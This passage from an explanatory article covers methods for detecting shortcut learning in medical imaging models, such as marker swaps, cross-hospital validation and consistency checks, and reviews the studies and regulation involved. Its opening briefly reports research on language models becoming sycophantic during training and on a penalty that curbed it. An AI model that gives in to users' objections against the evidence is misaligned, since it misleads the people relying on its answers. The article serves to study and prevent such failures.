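A few results cover models that produce text. The concept ranking that identified "wiring" as important for abnormal chest X-rays was for a multimodal model, and researchers have replaced activations in small language models to test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Fel and colleagues also applied their penalty to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to prevent sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects to an answer. One stage of training made the models more sycophantic, although a language model classified fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic,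 and filtering the data hardly helped. Penalizing reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy kept sycophancy close to its level before that stage, while the models still gained the other abilities from the training.

So an internal tool can act on a tendency that a data audit fails to find, even in a large model that generates text. The experiment measured how often the models changed their answers, but did not compare those changes with the models' stated reasons. None of the medical studies here made that comparison either.

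A tester could find a vision-language model's feature for chest drains, switch it off and have the model write its reasoning and diagnosis again. This would be possible because the model's image encoder resembles ones that researchers have already examined. If the diagnosis changed on X-rays where the original reasoning had cited only the edge of the collapsed lung, that would suggest an unmentioned shortcut. The test would not require editing the drain out of the image, but the tester would first need to check that switching off the feature had not also kept the model from detecting the edge of the lung.

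## Reading the tests together when they disagree

Two tests can give conflicting results for the same model without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In the table below, a false alarm is a result that suggests a shortcut where there is none, and a miss is a shortcut that the test fails to detect.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Must someone suspect the cue first? | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
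|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Which cues predict the label in this dataset? | Labelled data | Usually, or at least have recorded it | A cue the model ignores | An unrecorded cue, or one learned from other data |
| Partial-input test | How much accuracy remains without the legitimate evidence? | Data, and queries or a model to train | No | Real evidence outside the masked area | A cue inside the area a doctor would examine |
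| Counterfactual test | Does the answer change when only this cue changes? | Queries | Yes | A reaction to traces of the editing | A second cue that replaces the first |
| Reading the stated reasoning | Does the model give the cue as a reason? | Queries | No | A cue it mentions but doesn't need | A cue it leaves out |
| Editing the stated reasoning | Does the answer depend on the text? | Control over the model's reasoning | No | A model that rightly rejects a false edit | A cue that shaped the text |
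| Heatmap | Which parts of the image contributed? | Usually weights | No, but a reader must recognize it | A bright marker the model ignores | A cue spread over the whole image |
| Probe | Can the cue be decoded from the activations? | Weights and labels for the cue | Yes | A cue the model encodes but doesn't use | A cue in a form the probe can't read |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active? | Weights | No, but someone must name the features | A feature with the wrong name | A feature with no obvious name |
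| Test at a new hospital | Does the model still work there? | Queries and labelled data from there | No | Different patients or labelling | A cue both hospitals share |

Only the counterfactual test directly measures reliance on a particular cue in the input. The other methods are often most useful for finding cues to test. The hypothetical pneumonia model, which cites an opacity in the right lower lobe, shows how to handle conflicting results.

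### The audit finds a hospital cue, but swapping the marker changes nothing

Suppose 30% of the chest X-rays from a main hospital show pneumonia, compared with 5% of those from its clinic, so the site marker on each X-ray helps predict the disease. The hospital swaps the two sites' markers on 1,000 X-rays, and the model's answers change no more often than when it reads the same X-ray twice.

The hospital can conclude that the marker by itself rarely matters on these films, but the model could still recognize the site from image compression or contrast. The easiest next test is to calculate the AUC within each site, since this requires no image editing. If the AUC is 0.90 for all the films together and about 0.89 within each site, knowing the site adds little. If it is only 0.75 within each site, much of the model's apparent skill may come from telling the sites apart, although sicker patients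 at the main hospital could also contribute. The hospital should then change the marker, compression and contrast together.

A model can also encode which hospital an image came from while barely needing that information to identify disease. *Toward Clinically Ready Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suppressed hospital information in a pathology model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

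### The audit is clean, but swapping the marker changes answers

If a control edit in the opposite corner doesn't change the answers, the model relies on the marker, whatever the audit found. The model may have learned to use the marker from another hospital's films, or the marker may predict pneumonia only on portable films.

This reliance can be harmful even when the audit is clean. In the earlier example, the marker changed 80 of 1,000 answers. If technicians put it on half of all films at random, it would change the diagnosis of about 40 patients in every 1,000 for no medical reason.

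The next step is to sort the changed answers by scanner, department and patient age, then repeat the audit within any group where they are concentrated. The hospital could also ask the developer which hospitals supplied the training films and how common pneumonia was at each.

### The answer follows the reasoning, but the marker still changes it

Suppose the reader answers "no pneumonia" whenever a tester edits its reasoning to say the lungs are clear. Also suppose that, on 60 films, it switches to "no pneumonia" when the tester removes the marker and lets it reason again. Both results are consistent with the marker acting through the reasoning. The tester can confirm this by removing the marker but keeping the original reasoning.

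Radiologists should then look for the opacity on those 60 films. If most of the lungs are clear, the marker is making the model report opacities that aren't there, and the hospital could catch these errors by checking the findings the model cites against the films.

If most of the opacities are real, that check will find nothing wrong. The marker is then helping the model detect opacities it would otherwise miss, so the patients at risk are those whose films have no marker. The hospital should look for missed pneumonia among them.

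### The heatmap covers the lungs, but accuracy falls at a new hospital

A heatmap over the lungs can't rule out a cue such as contrast, which affects the lungs too. But a fall in accuracy doesn't establish a shortcut either, because accuracy depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the reader detects 70% of pneumonias and correctly clears 95% of other patients. Its accuracy is

- 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 93.8% where 5% of patients have pneumonia
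- 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 85.0% where 40% do.

The model is equally good at both hospitals, so a tester should compare the two detection rates, or the AUC, before looking for a shortcut.

The AUC can also fall for several reasons. Phuntsho and colleagues cite RETFound, a model for retinal images, whose AUC for diabetic eye disease was 0.943 on the dataset used to train it for this task and 0.822 on another. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could other cameras, milder disease or different labelling.

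To separate these explanations, the same radiologists could relabel a sample of films from both hospitals. The tester could also give the original hospital's films the new hospital's contrast and compression. If the AUC falls on these altered films, the patients and labels can't be the cause.

Comparing the score changes in sick and healthy patients provides a further clue. The conversion should lower pneumonia scores for both groups if the model associates the original hospital's contrast with pneumonia, but mainly for sick patients if the model has trouble detecting opacities in unfamiliar images.

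### When performance holds up elsewhere

Good performance at a new hospital is weak evidence against a shortcut if the cue is also present there, as chest drains probably would be. Phuntsho and colleagues add that a distant hospital may use the same scanners, image processing or referral practices. A hospital also isn't an independent test site if the developers used its unlabelled images to adapt the model. Of the 705 studies of adapted medical-imaging models that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation.

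Their clearest example of testing on future patients is EAGLE, which predicts a mutation in the EGFR gene from lung-cancer slides. Its AUC was 0.847 in internal testing, 0.870 at other centers and 0.890 in a later trial where its predictions did not affect care. The trial included only primary tumours, for which the AUC in internal testing was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for metastases. Performance on comparable samples therefore hardly changed.

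This is good evidence that EAGLE will work on similar patients, but it doesn't show which features the model uses. The model could make the same predictions at every center by relying on a tumour property that usually accompanies the mutation.

Reversing the link between hospital and disease is a more direct test. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) describes a design for pathology models in which two institutions each supply a different class of training samples, then swap classes in the test set. A classifier that ignored the institution would do about as well as before, while one that relied on it completely would get every answer wrong. The training data includes images from both institutions' equipment, so unfamiliar images can't explain a result far below chance.

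A hospital could do something similar with a finished model by testing it on pneumonia films from the site where pneumonia is rare and healthy films from the site where it is common. These patients might be unusual in other ways, so a small drop would still be ambiguous. A small drop could also reflect a weak link between site and pneumonia in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that models' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label in the training data.

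### Pooling can hide the failure

Combining data from several hospitals gives a larger test set, but the overall result can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose a model detects 95% of 900 pneumonias at one hospital and 50% of 100 at another. Its overall detection rate is 90.5%, even though it misses half the cases at the second hospital.

Pooling data before dividing it into training and test sets can also bring back a shortcut that the original test set would have exposed. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) shows this risk in a benchmark of children's chest X-rays. A classifier received only the properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, not its pixels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 0.992 within the training data but 0.496 on the official test set, where chance is 0.5.

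Merging the two sets and splitting them again at random could give most test films the same telltale file properties as the training films. If nine-tenths of the new test set came from the old training data, a classifier that used only file properties could score roughly 0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.496, or 0.94.

The result shows that the official test set can expose a shortcut that would raise a model's score on a random split. It doesn't establish that image models rely on these properties, some of which may disappear when software resizes the films.

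### Stable answers from a model that ignores the image

A model that ignores the X-ray could easily give the same answer about pneumonia however the question is worded, so its consistency might falsely reassure a hospital. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore combined rewording with a second check that removes the image, and sorted each case into one of four categories.

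| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

They tested MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, along with versions they had trained to answer reworded questions consistently. The table gives the results for PadChest, the larger of their two datasets. The last column adds the "Dangerous" and "Worst" cases.

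| Model | Answer varies with wording | Dangerous | Answer unchanged without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 81.7% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, some layers trained | 43.6% | 53.8% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained | 23.8% | 60.7% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 25.4% | 44.7% | 64.9% |

Training made MedGemma more consistent but less dependent on the image, and had the opposite effects on LLaVA-Rad. Across all ten combinations of model and dataset, the share of answers that varied with wording correlated at −0.89 with the "Dangerous" share. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because only a consistent answer can be "Dangerous". Using the last column instead avoids that problem and gives about −0.83, but the correlation weakens to about −0.5 without the two most extreme combinations.

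The "Dangerous" label is also too harsh for many individual answers. Suppose a model reads every film correctly but answers "yes" when it has no image. Its answer would stay the same without the image for every film that shows the disease. Half of its answers would therefore count as "Dangerous" in a balanced dataset, and 81% would on PadChest, where 81% of the correct answers are "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that their test gives an upper limit on reliance on text, yet they recommend flagging any model with more than 50% "Dangerous" cases.

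They also warn that "Dangerous" answers can be very accurate, at 96.2% for the original MedGemma on PadChest. The questions may explain much of this accuracy. Each has only two possible answers, so an answer that changes without the image also switches between right and wrong. The published figures therefore imply that this model would have been right about 98% of the time without the images, compared with 42.3% with them. Always answering "yes" would be right only 81% of the time, so the wording of the questions must reveal many of the answers.

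Another check gives better evidence that some models made little use of the image. When the researchers substituted random films, 78% to 97% of "Dangerous" answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of "Ideal" ones. The models were also more confident in their "Dangerous" answers than in their "Fragile" ones, so discarding uncertain answers would remove the wrong group.

For the pneumonia reader, the next test is to replace each film with one from a patient who has the opposite diagnosis. A model that reads films well should usually reverse its answer. If the pneumonia reader does, the hospital still has to test for the marker, because the marker changes with the film.

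### Turning an explanation into a prediction

An explanation is easier to test if it predicts what the model will do on other images. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language that predicts a model's output. A good explanation must be open to criticism, hard to alter without losing its predictive power, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it.

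Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates risk from images of colorectal cancer. According to the explanation, fat cells among the tumour cells should raise the risk score, while healthy glands and immune cells should lower it. The researchers moved a small window across the tissue so that one of these features gradually came into view. Fat cells raised the score as predicted, but healthy glands also raised it. Immune cells raised it in the example shown but lowered it in many other places.

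These tests can refute a claim that a feature always lowers the score. They are weaker evidence of what caused a change in the score, because moving the window also removes tissue from the other side.

The team then measured how well whole explanations predicted the model's scores. GPT-4o described each image patch and used an explanation to guess whether the model's score was high or low. The table gives the AUC of these guesses.

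| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The method distinguished sensible explanations from absurd or reversed ones. But the detailed explanation scored barely better than the short one, and the moving-window tests had contradicted parts of the detailed one. An explanation can therefore predict a model's output fairly well and still contain false claims. GPT-4o's mistakes in reading the patches may also have lowered the scores.

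The same approach would work for the pneumonia reader if the tester chose films with either the opacity or the marker but not both. Suppose 900 of 1,000 films have both or neither. If the model follows only the marker, the explanation "it answers pneumonia when there is an opacity" will still predict its answers on those 900 films. The explanation will be wrong on all of the other 100.

### What regulators ask for

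Medical regulators ask developers to validate a product for its intended use, which is broader than testing for a particular shortcut. Phuntsho and colleagues summarize guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Under the international guidance, clinical evaluation continues throughout a product's life. The Australian guidance covers validation, cybersecurity, software changes and monitoring after sale. Their summary includes no requirement to remove a suspected cue and compare the answers, or to check whether stated reasoning is faithful.

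Müller and Berens note that the European Union's AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and FDA oversight emphasize robustness, fairness and transparency. Shortcut tests would support all three aims, but a general demand for robustness doesn't specify which test a developer must run. A developer might offer good results from several hospitals as evidence of robustness, even if all the hospitals shared the cue.

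A hospital that has tested the reader for reliance on its marker should keep the paired films and run them again after every update. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that a new prompt, threshold or image-processing step can alter a system's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. The FDA's 2025 guidance on planned changes recommends that developers describe each change, how they will validate it and its possible effects, but the guidance isn't binding, and approval of a plan covers only the changes it specifies.
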